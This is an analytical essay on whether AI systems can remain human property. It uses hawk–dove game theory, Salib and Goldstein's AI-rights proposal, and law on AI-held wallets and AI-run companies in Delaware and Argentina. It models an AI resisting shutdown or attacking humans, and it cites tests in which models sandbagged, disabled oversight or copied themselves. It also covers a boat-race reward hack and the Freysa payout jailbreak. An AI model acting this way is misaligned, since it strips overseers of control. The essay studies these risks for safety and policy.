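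He also argues that institutions can react to a law more strongly than its wording requires. In 1996 the US Congress prohibited the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, yet funding for it fell by 96%. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that institutions look to legislation for guidance. The comparison is loose because the 1996 law dealt with an agency's budget, while the AI laws do not restrict research funding.

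#### Investment

Income from AI systems pays for more valuable ones, which are more tempting to steal. If a system's value, V, rises from 4 to 8 while the harm from losing a fight, C, stays at 6, a thief who attacks an owner gains 1 on average, and respect for the owner's possession is no longer self-enforcing. The owner can raise C by spending some of the income on security and lawyers. Investment therefore strengthens respect for possession only if C grows enough to stay above V.

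The assumption that AI systems are property seems more likely to strengthen than to weaken, because people who have paid for a system have something to lose if the law stops treating it as theirs. Greif and Laitin discuss a similar argument by the political scientist Paul Pierson, who found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had trouble cutting welfare programmes because growing groups of people had come to rely on them. Greif and Laitin warn that people who benefit from a programme do not automatically support it, so an explanation has to identify what has changed. With AI, the change is probably that owners would more strongly oppose a legislator who proposed to recognise AI systems.

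Business groups have not needed to defend this assumption so far. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the Missouri Chamber of Commerce opposed a non-sentience bill that would have written it into law, saying the bill's unclear definitions could lead to lawsuits and deter investment. President Trump had also issued an order discouraging state regulation of AI, which he considered a threat to a fast-growing industry. Ungovr attributes the failure of broader AI bills in Missouri partly to that pressure and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

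Concern for investment therefore helped to stop laws that would have reinforced the practice. Oklahoma's case is less clear. In High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026), Maynard said that many bills had stalled in the Senate that year, and that he didn't think his own conflicted with the president's order. Investors lose little when these bills fail, because AI systems are legally property even without them.

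#### Liability

If an owner must pay for the harm an AI system causes, even people who own no AI systems have a reason to insist that every system has an owner. If the system were recognised as a separate person, its victims could be left with a claim against something that has no money.

Liability can also make owners want to get rid of their systems. If a system is worth 4 to its owner but is likely to cause 5 in damages, the owner would be better off without it. Ohio's bill would make it hard for owners to give up responsibility while keeping the benefits, because it defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. It would also let a victim seek payment from a parent company that had deliberately left a subsidiary with too little money to cover such claims. An owner could still escape future liability by shutting the system down, but that would not end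 the practice of treating AI systems as property.

#### Attachment to AI systems

Ownership gives companies a reason to sell chatbots that people enjoy talking to, and some users become attached to them. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* cites a survey by a marketing firm, Fractl, in which 22% of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot and 16% had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. A marketing firm's survey is weak evidence for the exact figures. But if such feelings spread, more voters and jurors might come to think of an AI system as more than a thing, and treating AI systems as property would have helped to undermine that practice.

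Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Even if people came to believe that AI systems had such experience, they could still regard them as property, just as they own dogs they love. They might support laws against cruelty to AI systems before they supported giving them a right to own things.

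So far, people's attachment to AI has mostly led legislators to reinforce the line between people and AI. Maynard cited people who were trying to marry their AI companions as one reason for his bill. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law that prevents chatbots from leading minors to believe that they are human, alive or capable of emotion (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). The state can also ask a court to shut down a chatbot that breaks the rules, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law is about protecting children and leaves adults free to form attachments to AI, but it could also make the next generation of users less inclined to see AI systems as persons.

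#### Competition between jurisdictions

A state or country that recognised AI systems could attract companies that wanted to do business with them. Even one such place might matter a great deal if others honoured its decisions, much as US states generally recognise companies formed elsewhere. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina on how AI systems could hold assets may test this.

Among the states that have acted, imitation has been more visible than competition. Legislators in three states borrowed Utah's list, much as Sugden's drivers applied a familiar rule to an unfamiliar bridge. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce did appeal to competition for investment, but it wanted clearer and lighter regulation, not rights for AI systems. A jurisdiction would need a stronger reason than this to be the first to recognise those rights, such as companies willing to move there because of it.

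The statutes and liability rules seem to be strengthening the practice more than attachment and competition are weakening it. But only four of the states in the table have enacted a law, and slow changes in public feeling that don't show up in legislation now could have a large effect later.

### When a system can be copied

In the hawk–dove game, one contestant's gain is the other's loss, as when someone takes a chair from its owner. When someone copies a model's weights, the owner loses exclusive control but still has a working model, and may not even notice the copying.

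How much this matters depends on what the copy does to the owner's business. Suppose a model is worth 4 to a company when no one else has it. If a hobbyist who hardly competes with the company copies it, the model might be worth 3 to each of them, so the hobbyist gains 3 and the company loses only 1. If a rival copies it and undercuts the company's prices, the model might be worth only 1 to each, so the rival gains 1 and the company loses 3.

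As in the earlier case of unequal stakes, people who begin with no established rule tend to settle on the one that favours whoever has more at stake. The rule favours the copier when copying does the owner little harm, and owners learn to put up with it, but it favours the owner when copying ruins the owner's business. A convention of respecting ownership of model weights is therefore more likely to develop among direct competitors than between a large company and its hobbyist users.

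The calculation assumes that the owner can confront the copier before the copy exists. Once it exists, a fight may achieve very little, because the copier can make more copies in many places. Regaining exclusive control of files that thousands of people have downloaded is much harder than getting a library seat back from a stranger. Owners of secret weights must therefore rely mainly on keeping others out and on the threat of legal punishment. Possession gives them a claim that others may recognise, but little that they can defend by fighting.

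Some companies deliberately allow copying by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and run, which is called an open-weight release. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its licence let most people use the model free of charge, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for separate permission. Meta gave up exclusive possession but kept a legal claim to set conditions. An owner in the hawk–dove game would have no reason to do this, because the game leaves out what a company might gain when other people build on its work.

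A model also remains property after an open-weight release, which creates many holders who can each treat their own copy as a tool. Someone who thought that one copy deserved recognition would have to persuade its holder, and the other copies would remain in use as before.

Distillation is even harder to describe as taking something. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so that the new model acquires some of its abilities. The developer doesn't need access to the existing model's weights, because it can ask questions like any other customer and keep the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

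The dispute resembles the Roman one about a cup made from someone else's metal, except that here the owner still has the material. Copyright may not protect the answers, since a court could find that they have no human author. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit customers from using its output to develop competing models, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. AI companies also disagree with writers and publishers about training on other people's work. AI companies therefore have no settled convention about who may learn from whose output.

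Copying gives legislatures another reason to leave the law as it is. A legislature that recognised one AI system as an owner would have to decide whether each copy of that system was a separate owner or whether all the copies shared one claim. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because the systems could quickly outnumber humans.

But the weights do nothing by themselves. Salib and Goldstein point out that each working copy needs hardware and electricity, and a chip running one company's model is not available to another. A thief who copies a large model still has to find enough machines to run it, and those machines already have owners. Contests over chips, and over the money in an account, therefore fit the hawk–dove game much better than contests over weights.

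## What changes when the AI can contest its own ownership

An AI agent that could resist being shut down or sold would be a contestant as well as the prize. It would be in a similar position to the visitors in the earlier example, who never own anything but still yield because, with V = 4 and C = 6, they would lose 1 on average by attacking. That example assumed that C was 6, but a contestant that owns nothing may have less than that to lose.

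### When the losing side has nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, used this point to object to the bourgeois rule. He accepted Maynard Smith and Parker's arithmetic but argued that the value of winning (V) and the cost of losing a fight (C) depend on the rule a population follows. Where animals respect possession, V is higher because the winner of a territory can expect to keep it for a long time. C is whatever the loser could have gained later in life by retreating, which may be almost nothing if only territory holders breed and vacant territories are rare.

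Suppose a territory holder can expect 10 offspring, an animal that always retreats can expect 1 because it might find a vacant territory, and the loser of a fight dies. Compared with retreating, an intruder gains 9 if it wins and loses 1 if it is defeated, so V is 9 and C is 1. With an even chance of winning, it averages 5 offspring by attacking, 4 more than by retreating. It should attack even with one chance in five, because it would then average 2. At even odds, retreating is better only if an animal without a territory can expect more than 5 offspring, half as many as a holder.

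An intruder with no other prospects will attack even when it will probably lose, which Grafen called the desperado effect. Owners would therefore still have to fight even if they were stronger. Respect for possession can last only while the harm from losing a fight (C) is greater than the value of the resource (V), but that respect raises V and lowers C. In Greif and Laitin's terms, it would be self-undermining.

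The effect depends on territories lasting, on animals needing one to breed, and on vacancies being rare. Grafen thought the speckled wood butterfly was an exception, because its territories are patches of sunlight that soon vanish while new ones appear.

Other asymmetries can produce desperados too. Grafen calls an asymmetry "divisive" if respecting it would make some individuals lose for the rest of their lives. Adult body size is divisive, because the smallest animal would lose every dispute. A rule that favours older animals is not divisive, because a young animal that yields can win disputes when it is older, and it would lose that chance if it died in a fight. A rule that favours the young would break down, because an animal past its youth could not expect to win later by yielding now.

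### Replies to Grafen

Grafen thought possession could still settle disputes over things that matter little to an animal's whole life, such as one mating among many. He also explained why animals might seem to respect possession when they don't. An intruder looking for a vacancy or a weak owner makes many brief visits before it commits to a fight, so an observer will mostly record retreats.

The model by Kokko and colleagues is a fuller reply because its payoffs change with behaviour, as Grafen said they should. When desperate floaters die, the survivors have something to lose, so the desperado effect can limit respect for possession without destroying it.

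Other work on animals supports Grafen's claim that inequality threatens the convention. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) analyses a contest between equally strong players who may hold different amounts. Restraint backed by retaliation is stable when one player holds only moderately more than the other, but fails when the gap is large enough. According to *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, fatal fighting can arise between unrelated animals when the present prize is worth more to an animal than the rest of its life. In the example above, the prize is worth 9 and the rest of life is worth 1.

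There is less direct evidence. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that male speckled wood butterflies became bolder after losing a contest, and suggests that something like the desperado effect could be responsible. But the losers seem to move to other, possibly smaller patches, so they still have something to lose.

Grafen was writing about animals, but the legal difference between humans and AI systems is about as divisive as an asymmetry can be, because no AI system becomes a human by waiting. The reply from Kokko and colleagues doesn't apply well to AI systems. When a floater dies in a fight, the others have a better chance of getting a territory, but when a company deletes a rebellious AI, the remaining AI systems are no closer to owning anything.

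Still, an AI that owns nothing may have something to lose. If it shares some of its owner's goals and the owner keeps it running, it achieves some of its own goals by obeying. It has almost nothing to gain from obeying if it expects its owner to delete it or retrain it towards different goals. The desperado effect should therefore be strongest in systems that are about to be replaced.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

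Salib and Goldstein model this kind of conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue some goals humans don't share, and they can anticipate what humans will do. They are also moderately powerful, so people can't simply switch them off, but they can't overpower humanity without much risk to themselves.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

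| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have gotten 3,000 if they had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

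Only the order of the numbers matters, not their sizes, and Salib and Goldstein derive that order from a few assumptions. They assume that a successful attacker gets resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of what the two are fighting over (and more when both attack), and that attacking is better than waiting to defend. They expect attacks to be all-out, because an opponent that survives could strike back.

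The law gives the AI reason to treat people in general as opponents, including those who had no part in the decision to shut it down, because the police and eventually the government would back the company if the AI resisted. The company gets most of the benefit from the shutdown, while everybody else shares the risk.

In the hawk–dove game, a player who is certain to be attacked does better by yielding than by fighting back. Here, that player gets 0 by yielding and 1,000 by fighting back, so neither side has a reason to follow an ownership convention that requires it to give way.

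#### Why added penalties don't deter

Lawmakers could instead threaten to punish AI systems for attacking people. Salib and Goldstein think this would achieve very little, because an AI in this game already expects humans to shut it down. They compare the AI to a person who already faces the death penalty and so has no reason to fear a further sentence. Grafen's desperados are in the same position, since losing a fight leaves them hardly worse off than retreating.

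#### A right not to be shut down

Suppose the law instead prohibited companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein call this exploitation, and in this version of the game humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
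| AI obeys | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

An exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by ignoring it, so they exploit it. Because the AI has something to lose, neither side gains by changing course alone, and owning AI systems is self-enforcing here even though the AI could fight.

Salib and Goldstein consider the arrangement fragile. The right moves 1,500 to the AI from the 5,000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. If such an attack yielded only 3,999, no transfer would keep the peace. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by ignoring it. If humans ignore the AI, it does better to attack. With the other payoffs unchanged, a bare right can keep the peace only if a one-sided attack yields more than 4,000.

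The arrangement also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI, so humans would become less safe if they grew more generous and left the AI alone. The AI also has reason to doubt that the right will last, because its gains from the right are all losses to humans, who could repeal it later. This doubt grows if AI systems are becoming more capable, because the AI can infer that humans who expect to be weaker in ten years have a reason to attack now.

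#### How contract and property rights change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They start with an ordinary sale. Without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets 0, while an honest exchange gives each of them 3. Each is better off cheating whatever the other does, so no sale happens and both get 1. If a court can enforce the sale, a cheater gets only 2, so both keep their word.

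An AI and a company couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but they can trade again the next day, whereas an attack ends trading for good. After 1,667 trades, each side's total payoff is 5,001, slightly more than it would have gotten from a one-sided attack.

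Peace is then stable, because neither side gains by attacking a partner it expects to keep trading. War is also stable, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 otherwise. Salib and Goldstein accept this and see the law as a way to make both sides expect peace.

They don't discount future trades, and say that doing so would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is true only up to a point. If each trade brings a gain of 3 and there is a fixed chance that it will be the last, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance. The total exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if the chance is below 0.06%, and above that no number of further trades can make up the difference. In a second example, they set the gain from each trade at 4 and the gain from attacking at 10, and trade is worth more even if the chance is 39%. So the argument depends on how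 much trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize, and they offer both sets of figures only as illustrations. It also requires humans to keep having something worth selling to an AI, and they use comparative advantage to argue that humans will.

The right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI without property rights, because its owner could take whatever it earned. Salib told Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that if the head of OpenAI emptied a future model's cryptocurrency wallet, the coins would by default already be his. An AI would also need the right to sue, because if people could destroy it without consequence, their offers would amount to threats.

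Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that trade discourages violence: Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other tend to have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they are about people who could already own things, whereas an AI with these rights would be trading with the species that used to own it.

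### If fighting back is worse than giving way

Salib and Goldstein concede that the conflict could instead be a game of chicken, or hawk–dove. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts and is the hardest to escape. They don't work out the alternative, but it takes only one change to their numbers. Suppose a war would be so destructive that mutual attack pays −1,000 instead of 1,000:

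| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | −1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side now does better to give way if it expects an attack, and to attack if it expects the other to give way. There are two stable outcomes. Either humans keep control and the AI doesn't resist, or the AI takes control and humans don't resist. If neither side can tell which to expect, each might attack two times in three, as in the original hawk–dove mixture, and average only 1,000.

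A property convention could select one of these outcomes. If everyone expects owners to defend their control of AI systems, an AI that resists gets −1,000 instead of 0, so it gives way. The opposite convention, in which everyone expects AI systems to fight for their independence and owners let them go, would be just as stable. As in the simple game with roles, the payoffs favour neither outcome, but existing law and habit favour the owner.

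It could become unclear who possesses an AI that can copy itself. If an agent copied itself onto a computer that the agent's owner couldn't reach, it would control the copy in practice, but the owner would still have legal title. The agent and the owner might each expect the other to yield, and they could end up fighting, as Davies's butterflies did when two males held the same patch.

It also matters whether both sides have more to lose by fighting than by giving way. The table shows what happens if mutual attack pays −1,000 to some players and 1,000 to the others:

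| Who does worse by fighting back than by giving way | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither side | Both attack |
| Only humans | The AI attacks and humans give way |
| Only the AI | Humans attack and the AI gives way |
| Both sides | One side attacks and the other gives way; it could be either |

A convention can settle a dispute only when both sides have more to lose than to gain by fighting. If this is true only of humans, the AI does best to fight no matter what it expects them to do, and humans do best to give way. This is an extreme form of the desperado effect, because the side with nothing to lose gets what it wants.

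Humans would probably lose more in a war with an AI than by letting it go. But an AI facing a shutdown that would completely end its pursuit of its goals seems to have little to lose by resisting. The convention can protect human owners only if the AI can keep something by giving way.

### What an AI would have to forfeit

Property is one thing an AI could keep. Neither Grafen nor Salib and Goldstein give a formula for how much it would need, but we can get one by adding a term to the hawk–dove game. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a contest with its owner, and V the value to the AI of escaping the owner's control. C is the harm it suffers by losing, apart from any property, and A is the value of what it owns and would forfeit if it lost. If the owner always resists, the AI does better to contest when

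pV > (1 − p)(C + A).

Suppose V is 10 and p is 0.1. If C and A are both 0, the AI gains 1 on average by contesting and risks nothing, so it contests even though it will lose nine times in ten. If it owns property worth 2 and would forfeit it by losing, its expected gain is still 1 but its expected loss is 1.8, so it yields. Any property worth more than about 1.1 would be enough to make it yield.

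The amount the AI must own rises steeply as its chances of winning improve. With V still at 10 and C at 0, an AI with an even chance of winning would have to own more than 10, and one with a three-in-four chance would have to own more than 30. Property can therefore restrain a moderately powerful AI much more easily than a very powerful one.

Property could also improve the AI's chances of winning. The AI could spend its 2 on computing power that raised p to 0.2, though it would lose this along with everything else if defeated. It could then expect to gain 2 and lose 1.6, so it would contest after all. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to an AI's rights, such as a ban on improving its own capabilities without human oversight.

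Property deters an AI from attacking only if the AI can keep it by yielding. If the owner can empty the AI's account at any time, as in Salib's example of the wallet, the account gives the AI effectively no reason to yield, however much it holds. Property that the AI could hide and keep after a failed attack wouldn't deter it either. The AI's holdings must therefore be safe from its owner in ordinary times, but a court must be able to seize them after an attack.

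On those terms, punishment becomes useful again. Salib and Goldstein point out that a court could fine an AI that owned things, with small fines for small offences, or ban it from some kinds of business, just as a lawyer can lose his licence. None of this is possible when the only penalty is a shutdown that the AI already expects.

Property that an AI only expects to receive might also give it something to lose. In Grafen's account, young animals can yield to older ones because their turn will come. An AI that owned nothing now but had an even chance of receiving 4 later, provided it never contested its owner's control, would have as much to lose as one that already owned 2. The AI would have to believe the promise, though, and today no law would make the owner keep it.

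Letting AI systems own things could help people keep control of those systems, because people's ownership of them is more likely to be self-enforcing if they have something to lose by challenging it. Salib and Goldstein would go further and let an AI sue anyone who destroyed it, but such an AI would no longer be property in the usual sense.

### Whether an AI would contest its ownership at all

All of these results rest on assumed payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions are sensitive to them. If a one-sided attack had a payoff of 2,500 instead of 5,000, for example, neither side would gain by attacking an opponent that left it alone, and peace would be stable without any new rights. The payoff might be that low if the attack destroyed most of what the attacker hoped to seize. Nobody has fought such a war, so we can only choose between these figures by judging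 which assumptions seem reasonable.

Treating humans and AIs as single players is another simplification. A company might shut down a misaligned system even if humanity as a whole would be safer leaving it alone. AI systems may also have different goals, and some might side with humans. A system that rebelled alone would bear all the risk of defeat, but others could also benefit if it succeeded, so each might wait for another to begin. Salib and Goldstein reply that the first system as capable as a human could be the only one that matters for a time. Its copies might act as one player if they shared its goals and could coordinate.

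The objection from training seems to me the most serious, because it applies before any fight begins.

An animal's interest in holding a territory comes from natural selection, and its rivals can't change that interest. An AI's goals come largely from training, which its owner controls. If training produced a system that placed no value on escaping its owner, V would be 0 and the system would never contest its ownership, even if it had nothing to lose. Ownership would then be secure without depending on possession or the threat of a fight.

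Salib and Goldstein doubt that developers can rely on this. They describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting balloons. It circled in a small lagoon hitting balloons and never finished the race. They also argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal after shutdown. In experiments they cite, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by making deliberate mistakes or by trying to disable oversight or copy themselves to another server. At least some of this behaviour served goals the researchers had given the models for the test, so it is weaker evidence of what the models would do otherwise.

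Incidents in 2026 show that AI agents sometimes exceed the authority their operators give them, but exceeding authority is different from contesting ownership.

Training doesn't have to succeed completely if the AI also has something to lose. When p is 0.1 and both C and A are 0, contesting is worthwhile for the AI even if V is only 0.01. If the AI owns 0.5, so that A is 0.5, and p and C are unchanged, training only has to bring V below 4.5.

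## Ways an AI could hold assets

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Luna doesn't own the shop, and the people behind it could presumably take its earnings at any time. Holding property can deter an AI from contesting who owns it only if the AI's owner can't take that property in ordinary times and a court can seize the property after the AI attacks.

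An AI might hold assets by having the only key to a digital wallet, managing a fund that belongs to the AI's owner, running a company that owns them, or owning them in its own name.

### The only key to a wallet

Nobody needs a bank's permission to hold bitcoin or a similar currency. Many computers together maintain a public ledger of how much each address holds. Moving money from an address requires a long secret number called a private key. The software that checks the key doesn't check whether a human is using it, so an AI agent that can't open a bank account can still hold a key.

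Agents have sometimes lost their money easily. In November 2024, developers put an agent called Freysa in charge of a prize fund and instructed it never to pay the money out. Members of the public paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, one player convinced it that its payment function was for receiving money, and it sent the player the whole fund, worth about $47,000. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it transfer out about $100,000. Neither the player nor the intruder needed the key to the agent's wallet, because they could get the agent to make the payment.

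An agent's operator can usually get the key to the agent's wallet, since it sits on a machine that the operator runs. Engineers can prevent this by creating the key inside secure hardware that hides its contents from the operator. Developers from Nous Research and Flashbots demonstrated this in October 2024 with an agent that had its own wallet and, for a time, sole control of a social media account.

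The operator can still switch such a machine off, but if nobody has a backup, the coins stay on the ledger and nobody, including the operator, can spend them. An owner who wants the money would do better to retrain the agent to hand it over. The issuers of the main dollar-backed tokens can also freeze them at any address without having the key.

#### What the law makes of key control

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, like a jacket, and rights a person can enforce in court, like a debt. A bitcoin doesn't clearly fit either category. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, something can be property even if it is neither, and courts will decide which digital things qualify. The Act deals with what people can own and doesn't make AI systems legal owners.

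Under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most US states have adopted, a person controls a digital asset if they can enjoy substantially all of its benefit, have the exclusive power to keep others from doing so and to transfer the asset, and can show that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key. An AI agent with the only key seems to meet every part of this definition except being a "person", which in the Code means a human being, a company or another legal entity. If the agent's developer can't use the key, the developer may not have control either. Whoever paid for the asset would then have a claim to it that is very hard to enforce.

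Article 12 also protects someone who buys a digital asset in good faith, gets control of it, and has no notice of anyone else's claim. Such a buyer can keep the asset even if the seller stole it. A supplier that accepts coins from an AI agent might therefore get a better legal right to them than the agent ever had, although how a court would apply the rule is uncertain when the coins come from something that isn't a legal person.

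#### The Bermuda Declaration

The Bermuda lawyer Bourn Collier proposes that exclusive control should also give an agent a legal claim. He announced his Bermuda Declaration on Sovereign Agents in July 2026. According to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), eight of its twelve articles set out what agents would receive, including legal standing, the capacity to hold and defend property in their own names, and ownership of the reasoning and output they generate. The other four set out duties, such as accepting legitimate authority and taking responsibility for subordinate agents. The Declaration would apply only to agents that have exclusive control of something like a private key and answer in their own names, while other programs would remain tools.

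This is a private proposal with no legal force. Collier wrote it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and by the time of the announcement seven agents had affirmed it on a test network. Its reasoning resembles Hume's rule of occupation, in which exclusive possession of an unclaimed thing becomes ownership. But outsiders can't check control of a key as easily as the Yorkshire villagers could check a pile of driftwood with two stones on top. A signature proves that the signer has the key, but not that nobody else has a copy. A developer could keep a copy, let the agent claim to be independent, and collect the money later.

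### A fund within the owner's property

The Romans had a similar problem with slaves who ran businesses. A slave could own nothing, but his master could let him manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, goods, land and even other slaves. The slave traded with it, often without asking permission for each deal, but the master still owned all of it.

People who dealt with the slave needed someone to sue. Under Roman law they could sue the master, but normally only for as much as the fund contained after subtracting what the slave owed the master. Suppose the fund held 100, and the slave owed 130 to a supplier and 20 to his master. The supplier could recover 80. If the master knew that the slave was trading with the fund, he was no longer paid first from the trading stock and had to share that stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. If the whole 100 was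 trading stock, the supplier would get about 87 and the master about 13.

The master could take the fund back whenever he liked. If he did so to cheat his creditors, they could still sue him for its value, but the slave could not sue. The slave relied mostly on the master's self-interest to keep the fund, since a slave who expected to keep his earnings had a reason to work harder. Many slaves eventually used the fund to buy their freedom. A slave freed during his master's lifetime kept the fund unless the master expressly took it back.

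In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discussed reviving the idea as a "digital peculium". An owner would set aside a sum for a robot or software agent, and people who dealt with the agent could claim against that sum but not against the rest of the owner's wealth. They would know in advance how much money backed the agent's promises, and the owner would know the maximum possible loss.

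The AI agent would control the money in the fund from day to day, but its owner would keep the legal claim to the money and could withdraw it, as could unpaid creditors. A Roman slave could hope to become an owner, because the law allowed masters to free their slaves. An AI system currently has no equivalent route to ownership, so such a fund gives it less reason to be patient than a slave had.

### A company that an AI runs

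Another approach is to put an AI in charge of a company, which can own things that a slave or an AI can't. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that people could already do this in some US states with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, aren't normally liable for its debts. A founder would make the company follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members.

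Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies according to Quinn, want a more controlled version. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) sets out the plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on the plan. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states didn't clearly prevent an AI from running a company alone. Patibanda-Sanchez has been more cautious about existing law. According to Government Technology, she said an AI probably couldn't be used to start an ordinary LLC because of the "human touches" built into the process.

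#### What the Delaware draft would do

Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a company called an AIC would own the assets and the AI would only be its manager. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* instead describes the AI agent as able to own assets. An AIC would need exactly one member, which could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. During the trial, the member would have to be a company or other organisation. An AIC that lost its only member would have to dissolve, so a founder couldn't withdraw and leave the AI on its own, as a founder could in Bayern's scheme.

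The member must supply the company's capital and add more when necessary. The company's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The AI must keep a signed record of each of its actions.

In return for the capital, the member gets nearly all the power over the company's money. Suppose the minimum capital is $100,000 and the company has debts of $300,000 and assets of $1 million. The member could pay itself almost $600,000, as long as the company could still meet its debts and carry on its business. To get the rest, the member could dissolve the company at any time and keep what remained after paying creditors. It could also sell its interest without the AI's consent.

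The member could also change the AI's structure, abilities and training. If the company were left without an AI agent, the member would run the company and appoint a replacement within 30 days. The company would keep its assets, with none going to the old agent.

The draft requires the member to be loyal to the company and take care of its interests, but only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights. If the member emptied the company's account in breach of its duties, it would have to decide whether to sue itself. Creditors can enforce the duty to supply capital, but that protects what the company owes them, not what the AI has earned.

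The Secretary of State could also order a company to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member was about to break the law or act against public policy. The member could appeal only to a committee that the Secretary of State chairs. Each applicant would have to swear that it could terminate its AI agent when the trial ended, or earlier if the state revoked its permission.

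#### Where the proposal stands

The trial would last 30 months, and each company could take part for at most 24. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November 2026. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft. The legislature returns in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken. The bill would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass, because it imposes a tax.

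James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm. According to WHYY, he also worried that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors, and he asked for documents going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs. He wanted an answer by 9 November. The governor, Matt Meyer, told Delaware Public Media that he would wait until "the political winds die down".

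Comer may not be able to pursue the matter for long, because the Democrats take control of the House, and of its power to demand documents, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). But some Democrats in Delaware share his concerns.

#### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed what he calls "non-human corporations". His government sent the Senate a new companies law that would recognise the *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes this as a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. The company would pay from its own assets for any damage the algorithms or agents caused. One official gave the example of an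 algorithm that writes news articles, which a newspaper could hire as a company. The company's name would have to include the word "Automatizada", according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*.

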